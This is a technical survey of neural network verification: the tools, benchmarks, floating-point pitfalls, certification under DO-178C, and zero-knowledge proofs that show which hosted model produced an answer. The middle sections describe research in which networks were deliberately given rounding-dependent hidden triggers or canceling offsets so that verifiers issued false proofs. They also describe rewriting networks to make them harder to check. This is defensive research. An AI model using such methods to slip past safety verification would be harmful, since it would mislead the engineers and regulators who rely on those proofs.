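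Most of the remaining difference depends on the region, the number of inputs and the architecture.

A small input region leaves few neurons undecided. If x₁ in the two-neuron network runs only from 0.6 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3, then x₁ − x₂ is always positive. Both neurons are on, y = 2x₂, and the verifier doesn't need to split. The same effect helps with large image networks. Some of the VGG16 queries let a single pixel vary, which barely changes the values of many neurons, while others let all 150,528 pixels vary. A team therefore learns little about the difficulty of a query from the network's 138 million parameters unless it also knows how far the inputs could move.

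The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split the input ranges. With two or five inputs, it can cut the region into small boxes until the bounds in each are tight, however large the network is. This helps explain why lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters and two inputs were all solved. Cutting each of 3,072 pixel values in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so for images the verifier has to split on neurons instead.

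Two networks can even compute exactly the same function and differ greatly in difficulty. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that decided neurons become undecided. The first neuron of the two-neuron example shows how this can be done. Its input z = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and over that range

ReLU(z) = ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1

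The two sides give the same output for every input, but the left-hand side has one neuron, which is always on, while the right-hand side has two, both undecided. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the queries on a benchmark that included networks rewritten this way, and the next best tool solved 35%. A developer could presumably make a network harder to check, by accident or on purpose, without changing what it does.

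### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and apply an exponential function to turn scores into weights. A verifier can split a ReLU neuron into two cases, each exactly linear. Splitting the range of a product or an exponential still leaves a curve that the verifier has to approximate with a straight line, though over a narrower range.

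The contest's vision transformers had to be simplified before verifiers could prove much about them. They have two or three layers, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The two models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Even so, when each pixel could change by one brightness step, the best verifier proved 125 of 200 queries and left 75 open.

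The largest network in the contest's published table of sizes is still VGG16, with 138 million parameters. Current language models have billions, and their transformers haven't been simplified to make verification easier. The text benchmark, safeNLP, leaves the language model out of the proof. Its designers took sentences such as requests for medical advice, generated variants with the same meaning, and used an existing language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers. For each original sentence, they drew the smallest box around its variants and asked whether a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

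The verifier settled all 1,080 queries and found violations in 647 of them. A violation may not correspond to any actual sentence, because the box also contains points between the variants. A proof, in turn, does not cover new paraphrases that fall outside the box. Ladner and colleagues mention using such classifiers as filters, for instance to screen the requests that reach a larger system, which seems a realistic goal for now. A proof about the filter would not verify the chatbot behind it, and nobody has yet written down P and Q for "gives no harmful advice".

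Levy and Perl recommend statistics for networks of this size. Their method, RoMA, perturbs an input at random many times, records the highest score that any wrong answer receives each time, and fits a normal distribution to those scores to estimate how often the network would fail. It doesn't need access to the weights. On ACAS Xu, its estimates came within 1% of the exact figures in under 16 minutes. But the scores don't follow a normal distribution for every kind of input, and Levy and Perl make no claim about deliberate attacks. An estimated failure rate under random noise may be what some regulators want, but it doesn't prove that the network can't fail.

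### Stress in aircraft parts

Industrial networks are often much easier to verify than networks that process photographs or text. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that Airbus was developing to replace engineering simulations. Airlines usually maintain every aircraft in a fleet as though it had suffered the worst plausible wear. An operator could schedule maintenance individually if it could calculate the stress on each aircraft's parts from its own flights. Full simulations are too slow for this, but a surrogate network can approximate them quickly.

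Each network takes 216 loads and predicts 81 stresses, using two hidden layers of 165 neurons. The property is a form of local robustness. If every load changes by up to 5%, every predicted stress above 10 in magnitude must stay within 5% of its original value. For smaller stresses, where 5% would be a very tight margin, the prediction may change by up to 1. Airbus had previously checked this by random sampling, which tests only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 216 loads.

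Ducoffe and colleagues ran three methods in order of cost on 1,000 test points:

1. An adversarial attack, which follows the network's gradients in search of a violation. Any success settles the point.
2. CROWN, the linear bound method that α,β-CROWN extends, on the points that survived the attack.
3. A mixed-integer solver on whatever was left, with a limit of 300 seconds per point.

They applied this to versions of the network trained for different numbers of epochs (passes over the training data). On a computer with an Apple M2 Pro processor, two of them gave these results:

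| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points broken by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Points proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Points proved by the solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The order of the steps made verification between 3 and 16 times faster. A few hard points can take up most of the computing time. In the 500-epoch run, CROWN handled 552 points in 1.9 seconds, while the solver needed 307 seconds for 23 points, or about 13 seconds each.

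The verifier reached a result for every point, so computing power was not the obstacle, but the network failed at about 45% of the points. The networks were early research versions, and training them for longer didn't make them more stable. The failures were concentrated among the larger stresses, perhaps because the tolerance halves at the threshold stress of 10, from 1 just below it to about 0.5 just above it. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest training for stability and examining whether the property could be looser, though only the aircraft structure experts can say whether a looser limit would still be safe.

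They also expect verification to take more computation as the networks improve. An attack can quickly show that a network violates the property at an input, but showing that the property holds always requires a proof, and better networks satisfy it at more inputs.

### Training a network to be provable

Developers can make verification easier during training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each example. Training with interval bound propagation instead uses interval arithmetic to carry a small box around each example through the network, then reduces the worst error that the resulting bounds allow. This produces a network with tight bounds and fewer undecided neurons. Adversarial training, a less strict approach, uses the worst inputs that an attack can find. It tends to make networks more robust, but it doesn't train them to have tight bounds in the verifier.

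These training methods reduce accuracy. For the 2026 contest, Kaulen trained image classifiers with recent versions of them and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Provable accuracy" below is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness.

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Provable accuracy | No answer in time |
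|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Classifiers trained without this constraint have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years. A team that wants proofs against changes of two brightness steps therefore gives up roughly ten percentage points of ordinary accuracy. At eight steps the loss is nearly forty points, and the network misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered photographs. Few product managers would accept this, and it isn't obvious that they should, since a classifier that is often wrong on normal images may be more dangerous than an unverified one that is usually right.

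The computing limit can distort a comparison, as it does for the wide network in the second row. Its provable accuracy is almost six points below the standard network's, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images. If all of those could be proved, its provable accuracy would reach 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network might therefore be more robust, but the team would be unable to show it.

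These results are all for photographs, where thousands of inputs vary at once. Verifying a controller with five sensor readings probably takes less computation.

### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants to prove local robustness around 10,000 test inputs and allows an average of one minute each. Each version of the model would then take about 167 machine-hours, or about a week on one machine. Because the queries are independent, a hundred machines could finish in under two hours at the same total rental cost.

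The one-minute average is the least reliable part of this estimate. At the speed of the Airbus runs, 10,000 points would take between three minutes and an hour. For Kaulen's wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the 1,433 images without an answer took 398 machine-hours. That alone brings the average over all the images to 143 seconds, even if the others took no time. A team can estimate the average for its own network by first running a few hundred inputs, trying the fast methods before the slow ones. It also has to decide beforehand how to count unanswered queries. Counting them as failures is the cautious choice, and it gives developers a reason to build networks that are easy to verify.

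The 167 hours of computing produce proofs about 10,000 neighbourhoods, but not about the inputs between them. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their 1,000 points, although they chose them to represent the conditions in which the network would operate. By contrast, the ACAS Xu team's 186 queries fit into six machine-hours at the contest's time limit, and each proof covers every input in the ranges that the engineers specified.

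## Carrying the proof over to the software that runs

Most neural network verifiers read a network from a file and treat it as a function on real numbers. The product runs a compiled program, which rounds after almost every operation. A proof about the file is evidence about the product only if the program matches that function closely enough for the property to still hold, and the team has to show that it does.

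### From the training framework to the chip

A network goes through several conversions on its way into a product, and each can change what it computes.

- The training framework exports the network to an ONNX file, often by recording the operations of a single run. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, warn that the recording can miss branches that this run didn't take. A wrong padding rule at the edge of an image, or a wrong attention mask, can also slip in without an error message. The verifier then proves a property of a different network.
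- The ONNX file lists operations by name, and the names leave room for interpretation. In 2024 the official description of convolution was a single sentence without a formula, as Cordeiro and colleagues found. The definitions also change. By 2023 ONNX had 18 versions of its operator set, with 149 additions and 217 updates, according to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023). Two programs may therefore compute different outputs from the same file.
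- The compiler may merge or reorder operations. A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c and rounds once instead of twice. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 1.23 × 1.23 rounds to 1.51, and subtracting 1.51 leaves 0. The fused version subtracts 1.51 from the exact product, 1.5129, and returns 0.0029.
- Developers often switch to a shorter number format to save memory and time. Rounding errors grow, and some values no longer fit. A signed 8-bit integer stops at 127, so adding 1 to 127 overflows.
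- The chip may split a long sum among many cores and add the parts in whatever order they finish. According to *TAO* (2025), this kind of variation makes deployed networks nondeterministic, so the same input can give slightly different outputs on two runs.

Running the same inputs through the network before and after each conversion should catch the larger errors. The requirement determines how closely the outputs must match. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of agreement. At the lowest, the two versions share only their formulas. The second also fixes the number format, and the third also fixes the order of every addition and multiplication. The highest also fixes the registers and arithmetic units, so that the outputs match bit for bit. A lower level can be enough if the requirement allows some error.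 For example, if it allows an error of 3 units, and the trained network is never more than 2 units off on the test data, the deployed version may differ from the trained network by up to 1 unit.

Airbus Helicopters aimed to make its onboard software match, bit for bit, a trained network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight, which no onboard sensor measures. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) built nine versions of the software for two avionics processors, using different compilers, settings and number formats. Eight matched the trained network exactly on a test set of 2,110 samples. The ninth differed because its compiler had used fused multiply-adds, and the same compiler produced a match once a strict setting turned them off.

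This is still a test, so it proves nothing about other inputs. But a change in the order of operations would probably show up somewhere in 2,110 long calculations, which makes it more persuasive than most tests. The team also stored a checksum of the weights, which the on-board computer checks at start-up.

### Additions in a different order

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but just above that only the even ones. Suppose that a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216:

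(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In the first line, the exact sum 16,777,217 has no 32-bit floating-point representation, so the machine rounds it to 16,777,216. A verifier that works with real numbers gets 1 in either order. If the property requires a positive output, the verifier correctly proves it for the mathematical function, but a product that adds in the first order violates it.

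In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity planted neurons like this one as hidden triggers in networks that read handwritten digits, so that accuracy was 98.11% under one precision or order of addition and 0.11% under another. One of these networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, could be switched between right and wrong answers just by changing whether the images arrived in batches of ten or one at a time.

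They then tried ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the trigger that depended on precision and the hardest of the three triggers that depended on order. None of the eight environments they tested set off this hardest trigger, although a different machine might. They suspect that finding the worst possible order is NP-hard in general. The problem is much easier if the product always adds in one known order, because interval arithmetic that follows the same order and rounding rules gives valid bounds.

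### Sabotaged networks and ordinary ones

Someone has to design such a trigger, so the Szeged experiments do not show whether rounding can also produce false proofs for a team that plants no trigger. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found false proofs from two verifiers by searching for inputs almost exactly at the edge of the proved region. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how close to the edge such inputs have to be.

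Murray attacked a robustness checker that calculated in exact fractions and whose code had been formally verified. The checker uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over another class can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is greater than L × ε, no input change of size up to ε can overturn the answer.

Murray found 30 false proofs for each of three normally trained image networks, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. People normally use sizes from 0.141 to 0.3 for these networks. At those sizes, a search around ordinary test images found no false proofs, although such a search can miss some.

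Murray then sabotaged the networks. In the digit-recognition network, Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and made the next layer subtract the effect. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the subtraction leaves large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the checker still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. On the sabotaged CIFAR-10 network, the same search refuted 370 (7.9%) of the proofs.

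Rounding seems unlikely to produce a false proof for a team that trains its own network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic. An assessor who receives weights from someone else can't assume this, because a sabotaged network can look normal in every accuracy test.

### Leaving room for rounding

Murray's remedy is to add a term to the check:

lead > L × ε + R

R is an upper bound on how much rounding can change the lead anywhere in the region. Suppose the lead is 2.0, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, so L × ε is 1.5 and 0.5 of the lead remains. The proof still holds if R is 0.1, but it fails if R is 0.6, as it should, because rounding could then use up the remaining 0.5.

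For the digit network, the extra term lowered the share of test images with a robustness proof from 95.7% to 95.5%. For CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, then rose to 33.0% when Murray tightened R with measurements from a 64-bit run. Each check took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The method lost no proofs in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it could not prove robustness for any input. This is a problem because many products use 16-bit or shorter formats to save memory.

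Murray compared the method with ERAN, the only other public verifier Murray knew of that accounts for floating-point rounding on networks of this size. ERAN's 32-bit mode proved almost nothing on four of five image networks. Most other leading tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, nnenum and NNV, assume real arithmetic.

The new method covers fully connected networks that use simple activations such as ReLU and run under standard rounding rules. Murray checked the theory with the theorem prover Rocq, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

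### Verifying the C code

Another approach is to verify the deployed program itself. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary C code, and they model the rounding exactly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of these verifiers on 912 C programs whose right answers they had established themselves or, in some cases, taken from neural network verifiers.

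One of the programs computes SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to 15.0000029 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.9374999. A tool that models the computation with real numbers would not detect this decrease.

Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The table gives the average over the eight tools.

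| Programs | Number | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with limited sensitivity | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks that encode logic problems | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a pattern | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
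| Control networks from the verification contest | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability-density networks from the contest | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The tools returned no answer for the rest. The success rate drops to single digits when a program contains a whole network, even though these networks are small. Even the ones from the contest have only 64 to 512 neurons.

CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones, all of them false alarms. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake and declared ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none wrongly. (All of the benchmark's designers work on ESBMC, though they tested a released version without changing it.)

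Neural network verifiers had found violations of 208 properties in the contest networks. Manino and colleagues replayed these violations on the C versions and reproduced one for 206 of the properties. This is reassuring evidence that, for networks nobody has tampered with, the program mostly matches the idealised model, at least on failures.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers can also contain mistakes. Some use a general optimisation solver that rounds intermediate results, and an attack from 2021 exploits this rounding with a specially built network. In the Szeged tests, it fooled MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly. Other verifiers have ordinary bugs. Manino and colleagues traced a jump in wrong answers from the 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC to a faulty implementation of one algorithm. The bug had gone unnoticed until they published the first version of their benchmark, after which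 the number of wrong answers fell from 295 to zero.

A proof certificate lets someone else catch such errors. For the two-neuron network in the previous section, the certificate would list the two cases into which the verifier split the inputs, with a formula and a lower bound for y in each. A checker would confirm that the two cases cover every input, that each formula follows from the network, and that each bound holds. It can use exact fractions and needs no graphics processor or search. If a bug had made the verifier omit the second case, the checker would reject the certificate. A certificate would have helped the vancomycin team, which had to take Marabou's answer as an axiom in its Rocq proof.

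Certificates for networks used in practice can be very long, because they may have to list a huge number of cases. They also depend on the verifier's assumptions. If a certificate treats the network as a function on real numbers, even a perfect checker confirms the result only for exact arithmetic, and the product may still violate it because it rounds.

### TorchLean

TorchLean is meant to reduce the number of conversions. George and colleagues built it inside Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover with a small trusted core. Developers define a network in a style close to PyTorch's, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of operations with a precise meaning. The same graph can run on exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, so a developer can run the network and check bounds on it without exporting it in between.

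An external verifier may still do the hard search, but TorchLean checks the resulting certificate against the graph, so an error in the search doesn't lead to a false result. The checker handles interval bounds and CROWN-family linear bounds.

George and colleagues also proved that, for supported graphs, automatic differentiation computes the correct gradients if each operation's own derivative rule is correct. This is useful to people who train networks, but it does not show that a trained network behaves safely, so the certificate checker matters more to a team with a property to prove.

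The proofs don't cover the fast code for graphics processors. TorchLean calls CUDA routines through an interface that specifies what they should compute, and the user has to trust that they do. The same applies to Python and the other outside programs that TorchLean can call. The framework can check a certificate about 32-bit arithmetic, but if the product then runs on a graphics processor, the match between that arithmetic and the processor's still has to be checked by testing. George and colleagues tried only small selections of the contest problems, so it is hard to tell how well the checker would work on a large network.

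### A stricter version of ONNX

Few companies will rewrite their networks in Lean, so it would help if ONNX files had an exact meaning. In 2024 a working group formed to precisely define a subset of ONNX for safety-critical products, called the safety-related profile, or SONNX. The group's members include Airbus, Thales and the research bodies ONERA and CEA, according to *Dependable AI*, a news page from Critical Software, which is also a member. Roy and colleagues reported that the profile had no announced release date as of May 2026.

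The code repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* already covers a small set of operations. It describes each one in words, in mathematics and by example, then gives a formal specification in Why3, a program-verification tool, and an implementation with a proof that it meets the specification. Why3 translates the implementation into C. The only complete network in the repository is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Critical Software suggests using the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. Engineers could then trust the expected results, but the tests would not prove the faster implementations correct.

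The Airbus Helicopters team chose ordinary ONNX instead. Nicolas Valot and colleagues call the SONNX approach promising but object that few machine-learning developers use its format, and that fixing the exact algorithm for each operation rules out optimisations for particular chips. Valot also co-wrote a SONNX paper, so he is not criticising the approach as an outsider. Some trade-off looks unavoidable, because the freedom a compiler needs to produce fast code also makes its output hard to predict.

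### Qualifying the tool

An aircraft maker that wants to rely on a tool also has to show that the tool is trustworthy. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody checks its output. DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe) explains how to qualify a tool at each of five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the damage that a faulty tool could do. A code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, so it needs one of the stricter levels when that software is critical. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it usually needs TQL-5. It needs the stricter TQL-4 if the team uses its result to skip other kinds of work on software at assurance levels A or B, the two most critical.

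TQL-5 requires a written description of exactly what the tool does in its intended use, and tests showing that it does so. For a neural network verifier, the description would list the supported operations, number formats and rounding rules, as well as the exact version and computer. Qualification applies to a particular use in a particular project, so a buyer who hears that a verifier "is qualified" still needs to know for which project, at what level and in which version.

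In the helicopter project, Valot and colleagues generated their C code with SCADE, a commercial modelling tool from Ansys. Because SCADE's code generator is qualified under DO-330, they could leave out low-level tests of the generated code and the usual analysis of its data and control flow. They also used auto_LiRPA, a library for bounding neural networks, to show that no intermediate value would overflow, but they cite no qualification for that library.

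DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out when a proof can replace some reviews and tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The team must justify its claim that the method is sound, and must state and defend any assumptions. If the team proves a property of the source code and wants certification credit for the final program, it must also show that the property still holds after compilation.

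Each of these conditions is a problem for a typical neural network proof. ONNX has no formal semantics, most verifiers assume real arithmetic, and the compiler may reorder the additions. A certificate does make qualification easier, however. If an independent checker examines every proof, nobody relies on the verifier's unchecked output, so the team can qualify the small checker instead of the large verifier. The checker would also change less often than a verifier whose developers rework it every year for a contest.

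### What an engineer can download or buy

α,β-CROWN is the obvious first choice of neural network verifier for large networks, given its contest results. Marabou is the natural choice for a team that writes its properties in Vehicle. ERAN accounts for floating-point rounding, but Murray could not use it on a dataset of physics measurements because its input code is written for images. All three, like CAISAR, came out of research, so a company that depends on one should probably budget for an engineer who can maintain it.

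More tools are available for turning the network into analysable C. Manino and colleagues used two free programs, onnx2c and keras2c. The German company emmtrix offers another, the open-source emx-onnx-cgen, and emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026) reports that the tool passes about 98% of ONNX's official tests. Eclipse Aidge, also open source, covers more of the deployment process. The DATE conference abstract *Performance first, trust later* describes how Aidge keeps a traceable record from the trained model to the code and supports analysis of the worst-case running time. SCADE is the commercial option with a qualified code generator, but the helicopter team had to model its network in SCADE by hand and then compare the model with the ONNX file by inspection.

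Upgrades need care with any of these tools. On the 912 C programs, the 2024 version of ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers, but only 114 correct ones, less than half as many as the 2025 version. It is safer to keep one version for the whole project and to test any new version on problems with known answers before accepting it.

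## Proving to an outsider which model ran, and what the proof costs

A customer who receives the software can compare the weights with a published checksum, but a customer of a hosted model receives only an answer. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that such a customer can't tell which model wrote the text, whether the provider compressed the weights more than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

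A proof of inference lets a customer check which model ran without seeing its weights. Secure hardware and rerunning the model both provide cheaper evidence, but the customer has to trust the chip maker in the first case and someone who holds the weights in the second.

### Committing to the weights

The provider starts by publishing a commitment to the model's weights. In one common design, it encodes the weights with some redundancy, hashes small blocks of the result, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until one short string remains. Changing any weight changes the string. This structure, a Merkle tree, also lets the provider later reveal one block and show that it belongs to the committed weights.

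FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the provider has to repeat this step only after about 16 million requests.

### Replacing real numbers with remainders

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. In the simplest kind, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and every sum or product is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Solberg's system, Sable, uses p = 2,130,706,433. Additions and multiplications are exact, so their order doesn't affect the result, but the model's weights and activations must first be converted to whole numbers.

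Suppose a network multiplies a weight of 0.37 by an input of 1.4. If weights are in hundredths and inputs in tenths, these become 37 and 14. The product is 518, which stands for 0.518. The next layer expects hundredths, so the network has to round 518 to 52. A field has no operation for rounding, so the prover supplies the 52 and shows that

518 + 5 − 10 × 52 = 3

lies between 0 and 9. Only the right answer passes this test. With 51 the result would be 13, and with 53 it would be −7, which in the field is p − 7, or about two billion.

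Remainders also make it possible to cheat. If p were 97, 50 + 60 would equal 13, and a prover could pass off 13 as the true sum. Sable therefore proves bounds that keep both sides of every equation below p. Other systems use primes of about 256 bits. The values stay well below a prime that large, but each multiplication is slower.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. For example, multiplying the row (1, 2, 3, 4) by the column (5, 6, 7, 8) gives 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. The sumcheck protocol lets a prover establish this total without the checker adding up the terms.

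Label the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. The formulas

a(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and b(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 2x₁ + x₂

reproduce the row and the column at those positions. They also have values at other points, which the checker uses to catch cheating.

1. The prover claims a total of 70 and sends the polynomial 17 + 28X + 8X². This is a × b with X in place of x₁, added up over x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17 + 53 = 70.
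2. The checker picks a random number, say 3, where the polynomial equals 173. The prover now has to show that a × b, with x₁ fixed at 3, adds up to 173.
3. The prover sends 77 + 18X + X², and the checker confirms that 77 + 96 = 173.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 5, where this polynomial equals 192. The prover opens the commitments to show that a(3, 5) = 12 and b(3, 5) = 16, and 12 × 16 is indeed 192.

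A prover who claimed 71 would have to send a different polynomial in step 1, such as 17 + 29X + 8X². This equals 176 at X = 3, so the prover would have to defend another false total. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so with billions of possible challenges, the prover's claim will almost certainly still be false at step 4, where the opened values expose it.

Sumcheck takes n rounds to check a sum of 2ⁿ terms, so a billion terms take only 30. One sumcheck can cover a whole matrix product, because the checker can test a random combination of all its entries. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the prover's work grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, but the two matrices together have only two million entries. Proving the product can therefore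 take fewer operations than computing it, and the heavy computation that proofs require comes mostly from other steps.

### Looking up everything else

Functions such as exponentials are awkward to express with additions and multiplications. The prover instead uses a public table of every permitted input and its correct output, and shows that each input-output pair in the computation is in the table. The rounding test above works the same way, with a table of only the numbers 0 to 9.

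Suppose the prover looks up the remainders 3, 3 and 7. It declares that it used 3 twice and 7 once, and the checker picks a random Z to test whether

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7)

The left side comes from the computation and the right side from the table. If one of the remainders were 13, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 13), which no term from the table could cancel, so the two sides would differ for almost every Z.

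The one exception is a false value that occurs exactly p times, because it adds p/(Z − 13), which is zero in the field. This can happen in Sable, which needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and has a p of only about two billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰ and checks each group separately.

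*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) handles division and square roots without a table of results. The prover supplies the answer, and a range test checks it, much as in the rounding example. If the prover claims that the whole-number square root of 70 is 8, the test checks that 8² ≤ 70 < 9². Earlier systems reproduced the calculation itself, and *zkGPT* cites one that needed thousands of relations for a division or an exponential. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses the same square-root test in a design for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

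The prover can derive the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the checker doesn't have to be online to pick them and the prover can't choose convenient ones. The prover then publishes the whole exchange as a single file that anyone can check later.

### Where the cost comes from

An ordinary run of a model discards most intermediate numbers once later layers have used them, but a prover has to commit to them and account for every rounding step. For 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers in addition to the 700 billion lookups. Together, these come to roughly 80 million per token.

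The arithmetic is also slower, because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers and field elements take 31 to 256 bits. Memory can also run out. Proving a single fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model, as Xia and colleagues describe it, allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total. This fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

Nonlinear steps do not always account for most of the proving overhead, although researchers often say they do, as Jo (2026) does in *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML*. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the largest source of overhead changed with the proof system and the length of the input. In one set of fine-tuning measurements, opening the weight commitments took nearly the same time for 64 tokens as for 2,048, while the work on intermediate values grew.

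Attention becomes the main problem with long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. In Sable, each comparison adds a committed number and a lookup, and at 16,384 tokens attention makes up about half of the work.

Jo argues that choosing an activation function with a simpler formula can't reduce the prover's work per lookup in one family of lookup arguments, which represent a table address as a list of zeros with a single 1. The prover's work in these arguments depends only on which rows it reads, so reading row 5 takes the same amount of work whether the table holds exponentials or a simple step function.

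Shortening the address from 16 bits to 12 shrinks the table from 65,536 rows to 4,096. Jo cut proving time by shortening addresses without changing any output. A network could also avoid the table by using a function such as x², which field arithmetic can compute directly, but it would still need lookups to round the result. Qu and colleagues found that range tests for rounding were a bottleneck in their system, so they merged neighbouring rounding steps to reduce the number of tests.

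### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

In early 2025, *TopLoc* estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days. That is nearly 17 minutes per token, and it appears to assume a separate proof for each token. Newer systems prove the whole reply at once, after it is complete. They run the model once over the finished text to get its scores at every position, and the proof shows that each token follows from those scores.

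The table converts published results to tokens per second. Xia and colleagues warn that such figures aren't directly comparable because the systems differ in security level, number format and input length.

| System | Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | OPT or Llama class | 13 billion | one A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 124 million | CPU server | about 1.5 |
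| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | 124 million | CPU server | 2.9 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 270 million | CPU server | 1.4 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | one H100 GPU | 53 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | one H100 GPU | 110 |

zkGPT proves a single pass of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds and produces a proof of 101 kilobytes. DeepProve covers whole replies. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, report 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with checking times of 1 to 3.7 seconds. When several machines shared the work, the system reached 1,855 tokens a minute.

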